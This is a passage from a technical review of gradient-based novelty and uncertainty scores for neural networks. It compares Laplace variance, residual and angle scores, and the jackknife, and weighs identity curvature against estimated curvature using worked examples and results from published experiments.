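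Averages were more reliable than individual rankings. In most combinations of construction, method and model size, sentences with the target had more influence on average than the rest, though for reflexive pronouns they sometimes had less. Keenan and colleagues also average over hundreds or thousands of trusted examples, which should reduce the effect of individual errors. *Under the Influence* trained each model once and computed influence from gradients, so it doesn't directly test estimates based on sampling. It also didn't include anomaly detection.

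## Where the scores disagree about the same input

All the scores compare a new gradient with the training gradients, and most use the same few eigenvectors. They can still rank two inputs in opposite orders, as the Laplace variance and the jackknife did for the straight line. They disagree mainly because they give different weights to directions that few training examples share, and because some measure a mismatch by length and others by angle.

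### One formula with two limits

Take a network with one output, and let Lⱼ be the eigenvalue of nG along uⱼ. Multiplying the linearised Laplace variance by the damping a gives

aV(x) = Σⱼ [a / (Lⱼ + a)] (J(x)uⱼ)².

Multiplying by a doesn't change the ranking, since a is the same for every input. Each weight a/(Lⱼ + a) is the share of the prior's variance that remains in direction j after training. It is 1 in directions where no training gradient has a component, 1/2 where Lⱼ equals a, and close to 0 where Lⱼ is much larger than a.

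As the damping a goes to zero, the weight vanishes in every direction with any curvature and stays at 1 in the others, so the score becomes the squared residual outside the span of the training gradients. As a grows, every weight approaches 1 and the score approaches ‖J(x)‖², which doesn't depend on the training gradients. The damping therefore determines how much training data in a direction it takes to make that direction's contribution to the score small.

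Miani and colleagues write the Laplace covariance and the local-ensemble projection as sums over the same eigenvectors, and note that the damping controls how many of them matter. The connection becomes exact as the damping a goes to zero. This limit does not harm the ranking, because aV(x) stays finite even where V(x) grows without bound. As a grows large, the score approaches plain gradient length. This explains why the damping affected SCOD's detection only when Sharma and colleagues made the prior very tight, since a tight prior means a large a.

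Between the limits, the Laplace variance mixes two kinds of evidence. Sharan, Gopalan and Wieder (2018), in *Efficient Anomaly Detection via Matrix Sketching*, study the same formula for ordinary tables of data, where its name is the ridge leverage score. If the k largest eigenvalues are much larger than a and the rest much smaller, then

V(x) ≈ Σⱼ≤ₖ (J(x)uⱼ)² / Lⱼ + (squared distance from the top-k subspace) / a.

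The first term measures how unusual the gradient is within the familiar subspace, and the second how far it lies outside.

The formula doesn't cover every detector. Some keep only k directions, subtract a mean, use class means, divide by the gradient's length, or replace the prediction gradient with a loss gradient. Each of these can change the ranking. This is easiest to see in a model small enough to work out by hand.

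### Five inputs to a model with three weights

Suppose a linear model has three weights and label noise of variance 1. Its prediction gradient at an input is the input itself. The training set has 100 examples at (1, 0, 0) and 4 at (0, 1, 0), so nG is a diagonal matrix with entries 100, 4 and 0, and the data don't constrain the third weight. Let a = 1.

| Input | Laplace variance | Squared residual | Projection length | Projection ratio | Squared norm | Jackknife variance |
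|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common (1, 0, 0) | 0.010 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.010 |
| Rare (0, 1, 0) | 0.200 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.160 |
| New (0, 0, 1) | 1.000 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Long (3, 0, 0.5) | 0.339 | 0.25 | 3 | 0.986 | 9.25 | 0.088 |
| Short (0.1, 0, 0.1) | 0.010 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.707 | 0.02 | 0.0001 |

Novelty is indicated by a low projection length or ratio, or by a high value of any of the other four scores. For the long input, the Laplace variance is 9/101 + 0.25/1 = 0.339. The input's projection onto the span of the training inputs is (3, 0, 0), so the ratio is 3/√9.25 = 0.986. The jackknife weights each squared component by L/(L + a)², so the jackknife variance is 9 × 100/101² = 0.088.

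No two columns rank the five inputs in the same order. The ranking by Laplace variance also depends on a. The long input scores higher than the new one if a is above about 9.1, and the rare input scores lower than the short one if a is below about 0.04.

### Length or angle

The long input is much more novel than the short one by the Laplace variance and the squared residual, but less novel by the projection ratio. Both orderings are defensible. Raising the unconstrained third weight by 1 changes the prediction by 0.5 at the long input and by only 0.1 at the short one. But the unseen direction makes up half of the short input's squared length and less than 3% of the long input's.

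Length is the better measure of how wrong a prediction could be. The short input has almost the same Laplace variance as the common one, even though half of its squared gradient lies in a direction absent from the training data. This is correct for a linear model, because the prediction at the short input can hardly change and so is about as certain as one backed by 100 examples.

The argument for using the angle is that it ignores a gradient's length, which often depends on things unrelated to novelty, such as the brightness of an image. Seleznova and colleagues chose the angle for GradPCA partly because Guan and colleagues (2023) had found it more informative than the length of the residual when they applied principal component analysis to a network's activations. GradPCA's main theorem doesn't favour either measure, because in the ideal case it covers, any nonzero residual proves that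 an input is novel.

Estimation error is a stronger reason to use angle. Suppose the detector's estimate of the first direction is off by 0.1 radians, tilted towards the third axis. The input (3, 0, 0) lies exactly along the most common training direction, but with the tilted estimate its squared residual is 0.090, about 11 times the short input's 0.008. The projection ratio of (3, 0, 0) only falls from 1 to 0.995, while the short input's is 0.774, so the ratio still separates them correctly.

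The known error guarantees have the same weakness. Sharan and colleagues prove that sketching changes a vector's squared distance from the subspace by at most a small fraction ε of its squared length. The bounds for Sketched Lanczos and for truncation in SCOD also scale with squared length. Sharan and colleagues argue that this is good enough for anomalies, because an anomaly's squared distance is a constant fraction of its squared length. That fraction is 1 for the new input but only 0.027 for the long one, so for the long input the guarantee is useful only if ε is well below 0.027.

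The angle doesn't measure whether the mismatch matters. The input with gradient (0.001, 0, 0.001) has the same ratio as the short one, though its prediction is practically fixed. Its gradient is also so short that a small numerical error could change the angle a lot.

Projection length is harder to justify than either. *Frustratingly Easy Feature Reconstruction for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), which works with a network's features instead of its gradients, starts from the length of the residual,

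√(‖z‖² − ‖Pz‖²),

where z is the feature vector and P projects onto the familiar subspace. To simplify the calculation, it then drops ‖z‖² and uses ‖Pz‖ alone, describing this as another representation of the same error. The two scores are equivalent only if all feature vectors have the same length. In the table, the long input has the greatest projection length, so it would count as the most familiar of the five, although its residual is the second largest. The input (0.1, 0, 0) lies along the most common direction but has the same projection length as the short input.

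Projection length can still detect novel inputs well when familiar inputs tend to have longer features, and the paper predicts larger projections for familiar inputs. GradOrth's score multiplies this length by a measure of the network's confidence. If we rescale every vector to length one, the residual, the projection length and the ratio all give the same ranking. Researchers haven't settled on one measure, and *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still uses the squared length of the residual.

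### Rare directions and common ones

The residual and the ratio don't distinguish the common input from the rare one, because both inputs lie in the span of the training data. Only the Laplace variance and the jackknife distinguish them, and the Laplace variance is 20 times as large for the rare input. Without damping, a row that is repeated t times and orthogonal to all the others has a leverage of 1/t, a fact that Sharan and colleagues use. Here the leverage is 1/100 for the common input and 1/4 for the rare one, and damping lowers these values to 1/101 and 1/5.

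Whether a detector should separate the rare input from the common one depends on what counts as novel. Seleznova and colleagues define novel inputs as those outside the support of the training distribution, so the rare input is not novel by their definition. But the prediction for it is based on four noisy labels, so anyone acting on that prediction has good reason to be more careful than with the common input.

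The Laplace variance also grows when an input moves far out along a direction seen in training. At (10, 0, 0) it is 0.99, almost as high as for the new input, because 100 labels determine the first weight to within about 0.1 and the input multiplies that error by ten. The squared residual is still 0 and the ratio is still 1, so neither would flag this input, even though it is ten times as far from zero as any training example. These two scores may miss fewer such inputs in a deep network, because its gradient can change direction as well as length when the input moves away from the data.

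Truncation complicates the comparison because it treats every discarded eigenvalue as zero. If a detector keeps only the first direction in the example, the rare input's squared residual rises from 0 to 1, the same as the new input's. The detector can then distinguish the rare input from the common one, but no longer from the new one.

This change can be abrupt. In one proof, Sharan and colleagues construct a table in which adding a second copy of a row reduces that row's distance to the top-k subspace from 1 to 0. They assume a clear gap between the k-th eigenvalue and the next, because the subspace isn't unique if the two are equal. A deep network's eigenvalues often have no clear gap where the detector cuts them off. The damped variance avoids the jump because its weights change smoothly with the eigenvalue.

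A truncated residual also gives all discarded directions equal weight. *MaRS* (2026), a detector that works on features, instead gives more weight to the residual directions in which familiar inputs vary least, because novel inputs stood out mainly in those directions.

The jackknife separates rare inputs from common ones almost as strongly as the Laplace variance does. But it fails on the new input for the same reason as in the straight-line example. It gives that input a variance of exactly zero, and so ranks it as the most familiar of the five.

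### Centring, class means and assumed labels

GradPCA subtracts the mean gradient before it computes the ratio. This prevents any large component shared by all gradients from pushing every ratio towards 1, but it also changes which inputs look familiar. If the two groups of training examples are two classes, the average of their means is (0.5, 0.5, 0). Subtracting it gives centred class means of (0.5, −0.5, 0) and (−0.5, 0.5, 0), which lie on a single line, so the familiar subspace shrinks from two dimensions to one.

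The input (0.2, 0.2, 0) lies within the span of the training data, and its Laplace variance is 0.008, lower than the common input's. After centring, it becomes (−0.3, −0.3, 0), which is orthogonal to the line, so its ratio is 0, as low as the new input's. Centring also makes the ratio depend on the input's length. Doubling the common input to (2, 0, 0) lowers its centred ratio from 1 to 0.894, while its uncentred ratio stays at 1.

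Class means leave out variation within a class. Suppose half of the 100 common examples were at (1, 0, 0.2) and the other half at (1, 0, −0.2). The class mean would still be (1, 0, 0), so a subspace built from class means would still exclude the third direction. But the third entry of nG would rise from 0 to 4, so the data would constrain that direction as strongly as they constrain the rare one.

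Loss gradients depend on the assumed label. With one output, using the loss gradient multiplies the squared residual by the squared gap between label and prediction but leaves an uncentred ratio unchanged.

Suppose the three-weight model's output is the logit of a two-class classifier, and the label is the predicted class. If that class has probability 0.999 at the long input and 0.6 at the short one, the gaps are 0.001 and 0.4. The squared residual then falls from 0.25 to 0.00000025 for the long input, but only from 0.01 to 0.0016 for the short one, which reverses their order. With several outputs, the label affects how their gradients combine, so it can also change the angle.

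### Which score for which purpose

The Laplace variance is the natural choice for estimating how much error a lack of data could cause, especially in regression, where its square root has the same units as the prediction. It requires a sensible prior and enough eigenvalues to distinguish rare directions from new ones. The squared residual suits the narrower question of whether the prediction depends on anything the training data did not constrain. This score still depends on how the network is parameterized and, in practice, on k.

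The projection ratio is better for recognizing unfamiliar kinds of input when gradient lengths vary for unrelated reasons, or when the estimated subspace is inaccurate. The squared norm is mainly useful as a baseline, because a detector that can't beat it gains nothing from comparing inputs with the training gradients. The jackknife instead estimates how much a prediction would change if someone collected a similar dataset again.

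A detector can report more than one score. Sharan and colleagues keep leverage within the subspace and squared distance from it as separate scores. With k = 2, the rare input has leverage 0.25 and squared distance 0, the new input 0 and 1, and the long input 0.09 and 0.25. Someone who receives an alarm can then see whether the training data had too few examples of this kind or none.

### An experiment to separate the scores

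Most benchmarks can't show which of these differences matters, because switching image datasets changes the length, direction and rarity of the gradients together. The benchmarks run by Seleznova and colleagues come closest because they include both GradOrth, which uses projection length, and GradPCA, which uses the ratio. On the pretrained CIFAR-100 network, GradOrth had an AUROC of 0.929 and GradPCA 0.940. On ImageNet, the two methods scored almost the same without pretraining, but GradPCA scored much higher with it. The methods also differ in how they find the subspace, in centring and in their use of labels, so the results don't isolate the effect of dividing by length.

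The test with added features by Madras and colleagues is a better starting point. In this test, the novel inputs broke a relationship between features that held in training. Detection remained fairly accurate when the researchers added noise to these features with a standard deviation of up to 0.5, but they compared local ensembles only with nearest-neighbour methods.

A researcher could extend this test by including a controlled number m of training examples that break the relationship. To predict the result with the linear model, suppose each of these examples adds 1 to the eigenvalue of a direction that the other data do not constrain, the test gradient is a unit vector in that direction, and a = 1.

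| Score | m = 0 | m = 1 | m = 4 | m = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace variance | 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.010 |
| Squared residual | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Projection ratio | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Jackknife variance | 0 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.010 |

The Laplace variance should decline gradually, while the residual and the ratio should switch from novel to familiar after a single example. The jackknife should first rise and then fall. With truncation, the residual and the ratio would switch later, once the direction is among the top k.

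A researcher could compare length with angle using a ReLU network without biases. Multiplying an input by a positive number multiplies the whole prediction gradient by the same number, which changes its length but not its direction. Rescaling the test inputs could therefore make the familiar gradients longer or shorter than the novel ones. The uncentred ratio would stay the same for every input, while the Laplace variance and the squared residual would change with the square of the scale.

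The researcher would also need to retrain the network many times, with new random seeds and newly collected data, and measure how much the predictions vary at each test input. Comparing each score with this variation would show how well the score measures uncertainty, and the score's AUROC on inputs that break the relationship would show how well it detects novelty.

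## Whether estimated curvature beats treating all weight directions alike

The squared norm of the prediction gradient takes one backward pass to compute and requires no training data, so a curvature matrix is worth estimating only if it improves on that score. For a network with one output, we can write the linearised Laplace variance as

V(x) = r(x) ‖J(x)‖² / a,

where r(x), a number between 0 and 1, is the share of the prior's variance that remains at x after training. In the three-weight example, r is about 0.01 for the common input, 0.2 for the rare one and 1 for the new one, although all three have the same squared norm. Replacing the posterior covariance with a multiple of the identity matrix treats r(x) as the same for every input, which discards the comparison with the training gradients.

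Several researchers nevertheless report that the identity matrix works as well as or better than an estimated one. This could happen if r(x) hardly varies in practice, or if estimates of it are so inaccurate that using them worsens detection.

### Identity curvature in the last layer

In *Identity Curvature Laplace Approximation for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Zhdanov, Dereka and Kolesnikov (2025) applied the Laplace approximation to a classifier's last layer but dropped the curvature matrix. The posterior covariance is then I/a, where the prior precision a is the only quantity left to tune. They fitted a diagonal Fisher matrix, chose the value of a that maximized an estimate of how probable the training labels are under the prior, and then discarded the matrix.

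The last layer multiplies the features h by a weight matrix, so every logit gets the same variance, ‖h‖²/a. The value of a matters because the detector converts the uncertain logits into class probabilities, and a determines how much the variance flattens them. It wouldn't matter if the detector ranked inputs by this variance alone.

The table gives AUROCs for ResNet-18 networks, averaged over three training runs. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet.

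| Matrix | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far | ImageNet-200, near | ImageNet-200, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 0.900 | 0.925 | 0.815 | 0.808 | 0.819 | 0.895 |
| Empirical Fisher | 0.895 | 0.921 | 0.817 | 0.802 | 0.819 | 0.895 |
| Gauss-Newton | 0.889 | 0.915 | 0.814 | 0.800 | 0.818 | 0.894 |
| Kronecker-factored | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.803 | 0.778 | 0.817 | 0.889 |
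| None (highest class probability) | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.803 | 0.778 | 0.833 | 0.901 |

The identity matrix leads the best curvature matrix by at most 0.006, and the two are practically tied on ImageNet-200, where none of the Laplace variants beat the highest class probability. On the CIFAR datasets, the Kronecker-factored version matches the highest class probability to three decimals, so its posterior was probably too narrow to change the ranking. Sharma and colleagues had the same problem with their Kronecker-factored baseline.

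Zhdanov and colleagues argue that curvature can do worse than the identity matrix because the curvature matrix, with a few very large eigenvalues and many tiny ones, describes the features poorly when they form well-separated clusters by class. To test this, they trained a network on five classes from unrelated groups in CIFAR-100, such as flowers and insects, and then replaced the classes one at a time with kinds of tree. The identity worked better for the unrelated classes, but curvature worked better once all five classes were trees.

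They also trained CIFAR-10 networks with sharpness-aware minimization, which steers training towards flatter regions of the loss. The identity's lead fell to 0.004 on near images and 0.001 on far ones, which fits their account. But the curvature-based score rose to 0.919 and 0.939, well above what the identity achieved on the ordinary network, so the training method mattered more than the choice of matrix.

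Using the identity instead of a curvature matrix also saves little computation when only the last layer is involved. Fitting a curvature matrix took at most 37 seconds, and scoring with the Gauss-Newton matrix or the empirical Fisher was about as fast as scoring with the identity.

### Feature length as a simpler explanation

A common approximation for turning uncertain logits into probabilities divides each logit by √(1 + πv/8), where v is the logit's variance. When v = ‖h‖²/a and the feature vector h is long, this is nearly the same as dividing h by its length. If Zhdanov and colleagues used this approximation, their method mostly removes the effect of feature length on the network's confidence.

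Dividing the features by their length improves detection even without a posterior over weights. In *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Park, Jung and colleagues (2026) did this and used the highest class probability as the score. The average AUROC over the six sources of novel images in the same CIFAR-10 benchmark rose from 0.898 to 0.920, compared with 0.917 for the identity posterior. So the identity's advantage on CIFAR-10 may have little to do with the posterior.

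The calibration results also favor estimated curvature. Expected calibration error is the average gap between a network's stated confidence and its accuracy. The abstract says that identity curvature maintains calibration, but the results show an error of 15% on CIFAR-10, compared with 1% for Gauss-Newton. On CIFAR-100, the error is 65%, compared with 19% for Gauss-Newton and 6% for the Kronecker-factored matrix. Probabilities this badly calibrated can still rank inputs well, but they are poor estimates of uncertainty.

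### Curvature estimated from substitute data

Another argument for using the identity matrix is that the training data of large language models are usually unavailable. Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026) argue in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* that a curvature matrix estimated from other text can be worse than none. Their score is ‖g‖², where g is the gradient of a predicted probability with respect to the weights.

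Let C be the true posterior covariance, D its diagonal, and D̂ a diagonal estimated from substitute data. The errors of the two approximations are

gᵀCg − gᵀD̂g = gᵀ(C − D)g + Σᵢ gᵢ²(Dᵢ − D̂ᵢ),

gᵀCg − ‖g‖² = gᵀ(C − D)g + Σᵢ gᵢ²(Dᵢ − 1).

Both approximations ignore interactions between weights, so they share the error term gᵀ(C − D)g. Which is better depends on whether D̂ᵢ or 1 is closer to each weight's true variance, especially for the weights that affect the prediction most. Estimating D̂ᵢ from substitute data makes it too small for weights those data use heavily and too large for weights they rarely use. Grünefeld and colleagues conclude that this error depends on the topics of the substitute data, while the identity's error does not.

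The last claim is too strong, because the identity's error, Dᵢ − 1, also depends on the training data through Dᵢ. This error is the structure a novelty detector needs, and the identity omits it for every input. The decomposition also covers only diagonal estimates, so it doesn't apply to methods such as SCOD that keep the leading eigenvectors.

They first illustrated the problem with a network of 1,185 weights that classifies points in a plane. They estimated one curvature matrix from the points in the top half and another from those in the bottom half. For a boundary made of concentric rings, the bottom-half matrix made the average uncertainty 19 times as high in the top half as in the bottom, while the identity matrix gave a ratio of 1.06. The higher uncertainty in the top half was an error because the network had trained on both halves. If it had trained only on the bottom half, that uncertainty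 would have been right. The example is therefore evidence against estimating curvature from the wrong data, and only weak evidence against using curvature at all.

The second test used DistilBERT, a small language model, fine-tuned to sort messages from 20 online newsgroups by group. Grünefeld and colleagues estimated five last-layer matrices from 200 messages each. Four of these matrices each used messages from a single broad topic, and the fifth used a representative mix. They also estimated a reference matrix from all the samples combined. They then ranked 200 test messages by uncertainty under each matrix and compared the rankings with the one from the reference matrix. They also measured how unevenly each matrix distorted the uncertainty across topics, as the standard deviation of the distortion divided by its mean.

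| Matrix | Rank correlation with the reference | Unevenness across topics |
|---|---|---|
| Representative sample | 0.984 | 0.13 |
| Identity | 0.979 | 0.21 |
| Science only | 0.962 | 0.33 |
| Recreation only | 0.946 | 0.40 |
| Computers only | 0.928 | 0.60 |
| Politics and religion only | 0.920 | 0.57 |

Each matrix estimated from a single topic understated uncertainty most on that topic. Mixing topics didn't reliably help. Of the ten mixtures of two or three topics, only two were more even than the identity matrix, though the paper's text gives the number as three. Someone who doesn't know what a model was trained on can't tell which mixtures are safe.

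The same table also supports using curvature, since an estimate from a representative sample of only 200 messages beat the identity on both measures. Its advantage is clearer in the ordinary correlation, which accounts for the size of the scores (0.940 against 0.889). However, the reference is also a Laplace estimate, with a damping of 1, and the identity's rank correlation of 0.979 with it suggests that curvature had little effect on the reference's ranking. All the test messages came from familiar groups, so the experiment doesn't show how either approach ranks novel inputs.

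### Tests against posterior sampling

For small networks, Grünefeld and colleagues could compare both scores with the quantity the scores approximate, the variance of the predictions across weights drawn from the posterior. They drew the weights with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which samples the posterior itself instead of a Gaussian approximation. The table gives the rank correlation of each score with this variance.

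| Problem | Identity | Laplace with curvature |
|---|---|---|
| Classification, straight boundary | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Classification, four alternating quadrants | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Classification, rings | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Regression, straight line | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Regression, nonlinear curve | 0.81 | 0.97 |

Curvature hardly helped in classification, but the experiment couldn't easily have shown a benefit. With two classes, the scores with and without curvature both contain the factor [q(1 − q)]², where q is the predicted probability. This factor is more than 60,000 times as large at q = 0.5 as at q = 0.999, so it can dominate both rankings. The rank correlation between the two scores was at least 0.98 on all three problems.

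Regression has no such factor, so it is a fairer test of the matrix. In the straight-line model, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian was only 3.2 times the smallest, so the inverse was close to a multiple of the identity. In the nonlinear model, which had 97 weights, the largest was about 15,000 times the smallest, and using curvature worked clearly better than treating all directions alike. This agrees with SCOD's results, which were also strongest in regression.

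Grünefeld and colleagues then varied the size of a network that classifies points on rings. The identity's rank correlation with the sampled variance was 0.97 for 12 weights. It fell to 0.68 for 1,284 weights, partly recovered, fell again to 0.66 for 17,412, and then rose to 0.87 for about a million.

They attribute the dip to the shape of the posterior. In the smallest model, the data constrain all the weights about equally. At intermediate sizes, the data constrain many directions but very unevenly, so the identity matrix describes the posterior poorly. Once there are far more weights than training examples, most directions have no curvature, so their variance is set by the prior, which treats all directions alike.

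A second series of experiments replaced sampling with variational inference, which fits a Gaussian with independent weights and can handle larger networks. The rank correlation stayed at 0.96 or above. The ordinary correlation fell to 0.64 when the number of weights was roughly a third of the number of training examples, rose to 0.79 at 266,000 weights, and fell to 0.70 at 67 million, the largest size. The paper describes the trend as "monotonically improving", which these figures contradict. Like the identity, the reference in this series ignores interactions between weights. Neither series includes a curvature-based score, so they don't show whether curvature stops helping as networks grow.

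### Whether damping dominates at scale

The theoretical argument for using the identity in large networks rests on the damped inverse, (nG + aI)⁻¹, where a sets the damping. In any direction where the curvature is far below a, this matrix acts like I/a. A large network has millions of such directions and relatively few steep ones, so the matrix acts like a multiple of the identity in almost every direction. Grünefeld and colleagues cite two studies of language models in support. Li and colleagues (2025) found that damping dominated the Hessian, and Kwon and colleagues (2023) found that an iterative method for inverting the Hessian gave the same results as the identity on a model with 13 billion weights.

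But a novelty score depends on where the gradients lie, and familiar gradients lie mostly in the steep directions. In the network that Wu and colleagues studied, only 0.6% of the squared length of a typical familiar gradient lay outside 200 of the 11.2 million directions, compared with 76% for house numbers. If the curvature is far above the damping in those 200 directions and far below it elsewhere, the damped inverse acts like I/a in 99.998% of directions, yet r(x) is about 0.006 for the familiar images and 0.76 for the house numbers. A score that used the identity instead would not capture this difference of more than a hundredfold.

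The damping argument works only if a is large even compared with the steepest curvature, or if familiar and novel gradients are spread over the steep directions in the same proportion. The first condition can hold in practice. When Rosso and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-2, adding data didn't reduce its uncertainty, as one would expect if the prior dominated. In that case, though, the identity is only as good as a Laplace variance that no longer depends on the training data.

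Grünefeld and colleagues also cite the results of Bergamin and colleagues as a precedent for using the identity. In those results, weighting the gradients helped on some pairs of image datasets and hurt on others. Dauncey and colleagues used a compromise, a separate multiple of the identity for each layer.

### Choosing the prior precision

The value of a determines how much the curvature matters, so a fair comparison requires a sound way to choose it. The usual method maximizes the marginal likelihood, the probability of the training labels averaged over the prior. Under the Laplace approximation, its logarithm is

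log p(labels | θ*) − ½ Σⱼ log(1 + nλⱼ/a) − (a/2)‖θ*‖²,

up to a constant. The middle term favours a large a, because it penalizes a prior much wider than the posterior. The last term favours a small one, because a narrow prior around zero makes the trained weights improbable.

Zhdanov and colleagues tried a variant that set the curvature to zero before choosing a. In this formula, that removes the middle term and moves the optimum to a = 0, so the value they obtained depends on when the optimization stopped. This variant still beat their main method in four of six comparisons. On CIFAR-10, lowering a from 7 to 1 raised the AUROC from 0.888 to 0.903 on near images and from 0.909 to 0.922 on far ones. These gains exceed the identity's lead over the empirical Fisher, so some of that lead may come from the effective width of the posterior.

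Pal and Rai (2026) show in *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* that rescaling a ReLU unit's weights without changing the network's function still changes the gradients, the curvature and the squared weight norm ‖θ*‖², and therefore the chosen prior precision. They applied 20 random rescalings of this kind to one trained network. The largest prior precision chosen by marginal likelihood was 4.14 times the smallest, and the predicted probability of a class for the same image differed by up to 0.26 between rescalings.

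This problem affects the identity more than it affects a curvature matrix. Consider a network with two hidden units, each connected to one input, with incoming and outgoing weights of 1. The squared gradient norm is 2 at both (1, 0) and (0, 1). If we multiply the first unit's incoming weight by 4 and divide its outgoing weight by 4, the network computes the same function, but the squared norm at (1, 0) becomes 16.06, eight times that at (0, 1). Suppose the training set contains one example at each input, with label noise of variance 1 and a = 1. The Laplace variance is 0.67 at both inputs before the rescaling, which raises it to only 0.94 at (1, 0) because the curvature changes along with the gradient and cancels most of the effect. With less damping, the difference would be even smaller.

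Pal and Rai solve the problem by rescaling every unit to a standard form before fitting the posterior. A parameter γ sets the balance between the lengths of a unit's incoming and outgoing weights, and they also choose γ by marginal likelihood. This removes the differences between rescaled copies, apart from rounding errors. For a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, the calibration error fell from 0.25 to 0.13. Without the correction, the network's average confidence was 53%, although its accuracy was 77%.

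Random rescaling exaggerates how serious the problem is in practice. Across 20 networks trained in the same way from different starting points, the logarithm of the chosen precision varied only about a twentieth as much as it did under random rescaling. Normalization layers, which most modern image classifiers contain, break the symmetry that the method relies on, so the ResNet experiments applied it only to the last layer. The trained networks were already close to the standard form in that layer, and the correction did not improve their predictions. The experiments did not test novelty detection.

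### Curvature at the input itself

Park and colleagues measure how sharply the loss curves in weight space on the test inputs, rather than estimating curvature from the training data. For a CIFAR-10 network, the trace of the Hessian averaged 2,911 on familiar images and 20,876 on near-novel ones. It was also higher for novel images on CIFAR-100 and two versions of ImageNet.

This might look like evidence for curvature, but it is closer to evidence for the identity. The Gauss-Newton part of the trace at a single input is

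Tr(F(x)) = Tr(Λ(x)J(x)J(x)ᵀ),

which is SCOD's score, Tr(F(x)Σ), with the identity in place of the posterior covariance Σ. It measures how sensitive the predictions are to equal changes in all the weights, and doesn't compare the input's gradient with the training gradients.

Computing this trace for every input is slow, so their detector, FOLD, measures curvature with respect to the last layer's features instead. It uses the energy, the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the logits. If w_c is the last layer's weight vector for class c and p_c is its predicted probability, the trace is

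Σ_c p_c ‖w_c − w̄‖², where w̄ = Σ_c p_c w_c.

The score is therefore the spread of the class weight vectors under the predicted probabilities. It is high when the network divides its probability between classes with very different weights, and zero when it assigns all the probability to one class. FOLD first divides the features by ‖h‖^α, with α between 0 and 1, so that long feature vectors don't concentrate the probability on one class.

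Its average AUROC over four benchmarks was 0.872, compared with 0.862 for nearest neighbours. Adding ReAct, which clips large activations, raised the average to 0.879. This result is the source of the 1.63-point gain reported in the abstract. But Park and colleagues chose α for these results using a separate set of novel images. When they chose it using only familiar images, the average was 0.862, the same as nearest neighbours.

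Most of the improvement on CIFAR-10 comes from rescaling the features. Full rescaling raised FOLD's score from 0.897 to 0.925 and that of the highest class probability from 0.898 to 0.920. The paper has no Laplace or gradient-norm baseline, so it doesn't show whether curvature from the training data would have improved the scores further.

### A comparison that could settle the question

The easiest useful experiment would be to compute r(x) = aV(x)/‖J(x)‖² for familiar and novel inputs, using a network whose training data are available, and check how well this ratio separates the two groups. If its distribution is the same for both, replacing the estimated curvature with the identity does not worsen detection. The ratio should use gradients of the logits, because gradients of the probabilities would make both scores also depend on the network's confidence.

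A full comparison would hold the network and the set of weights fixed and change only the matrix. It would test the identity, one multiple of the identity per layer, the projection that removes steep directions, and the damped inverse. The projection matters because Miani and colleagues found that keeping the eigenvalues made no difference once a detector had the right directions, but they did not include the plain gradient norm in that comparison. Each estimated matrix would need versions from all the training data, from small representative samples, and from substitute text or images, to separate the benefit of curvature from the harm from estimating it on the wrong data.

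The researcher would have to choose the damping by the same rule for every method, without using novel inputs, and put ReLU networks without normalization layers into a standard form before comparing methods. The baselines should include the highest class probability on length-normalized features, since it accounts for much of the gain on CIFAR-10. Repeating the comparison on networks with a thousand to many millions of weights, in regression and classification, would test the damping argument. If that argument is right, the damped inverse should lose its advantage over the identity as the network grows, even when the researcher estimates the inverse from the real training data.

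## Whether a novel input is an uncertain one

Researchers often test a score on novel images instead of comparing it with the posterior variance, although these are different tests. *probly* (2026), which compares many uncertainty methods, describes out-of-distribution detection as mostly a proxy for the quality of epistemic uncertainty. The idea is that a model is most clearly ignorant about inputs from a distribution absent from training, so a good estimate of epistemic uncertainty should be higher for those inputs.

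Novelty, epistemic uncertainty and error depend on different things. Novelty depends on the input and the distribution of the training inputs. Epistemic uncertainty depends on how much predictions vary among the models that remain plausible after training. Error depends on the prediction and the correct answer. A noisy photograph of a cat may be novel even if every plausible classifier labels it correctly. A popular misconception may appear thousands of times in a language model's training text, so the model can repeat it confidently even though it is false.

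### Certainty far from the data

Grünefeld and colleagues chose not to validate their gradient score on novel inputs because, as they point out, a linear classifier can't have high epistemic uncertainty far from its decision boundary, however far the input is from the training data.

A classifier with two inputs and the logit θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ shows the problem. Suppose the training inputs surround the origin and lie within about two units of it. After training, θ₁ and θ₂ are uncorrelated, with posterior means of 2 and 0 and a standard deviation of 0.2 each. The table gives the probability of the first class for logits within two standard deviations of the mean.

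| Input | Logit | Class probability | Logit variance | SCOD score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 ± 0.2 | 0.83 to 0.92 | 0.04 | 0.004 |
| (10, 0) | 20 ± 2 | above 0.999999 | 4 | 0.000000008 |
| (0, 10) | 0 ± 2 | 0.02 to 0.98 | 4 | 1 |

The inputs (10, 0) and (0, 10) are both far from the data. A small rotation of the boundary changes the predicted class at (0, 10), but no plausible rotation changes it at (10, 0), so all plausible classifiers agree there.

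Whether a score flags (10, 0) depends on what it measures. The logit variance at (10, 0) is 100 times the variance at (1, 0). SCOD's score includes the factor q(1 − q), which makes (10, 0) appear the most familiar of the three inputs. The squared residual is zero for all three because the training gradients span the whole plane. The objection therefore applies to disagreement about the class and to the residual, but not to disagreement about the logit.

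Ulmer and Cinà (2020), in *Know Your Limits*, extend the argument to ReLU networks. A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many regions and is linear within each one. If a single feature keeps growing, the input eventually stays in one region, where every logit changes at a constant rate. The paper proves that the class probabilities then converge to fixed values, provided that every logit depends on every feature in that region. Entropy and other uncertainty measures computed from the probabilities also converge, even for ensembles and variational methods.

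The fixed level can still be high if the members of an ensemble predict different classes, but moving the input further away no longer raises it. The theorem concerns extreme feature values, so it doesn't show that these measures fail on ordinary novel photographs.

### How the prior determines what is uncertain

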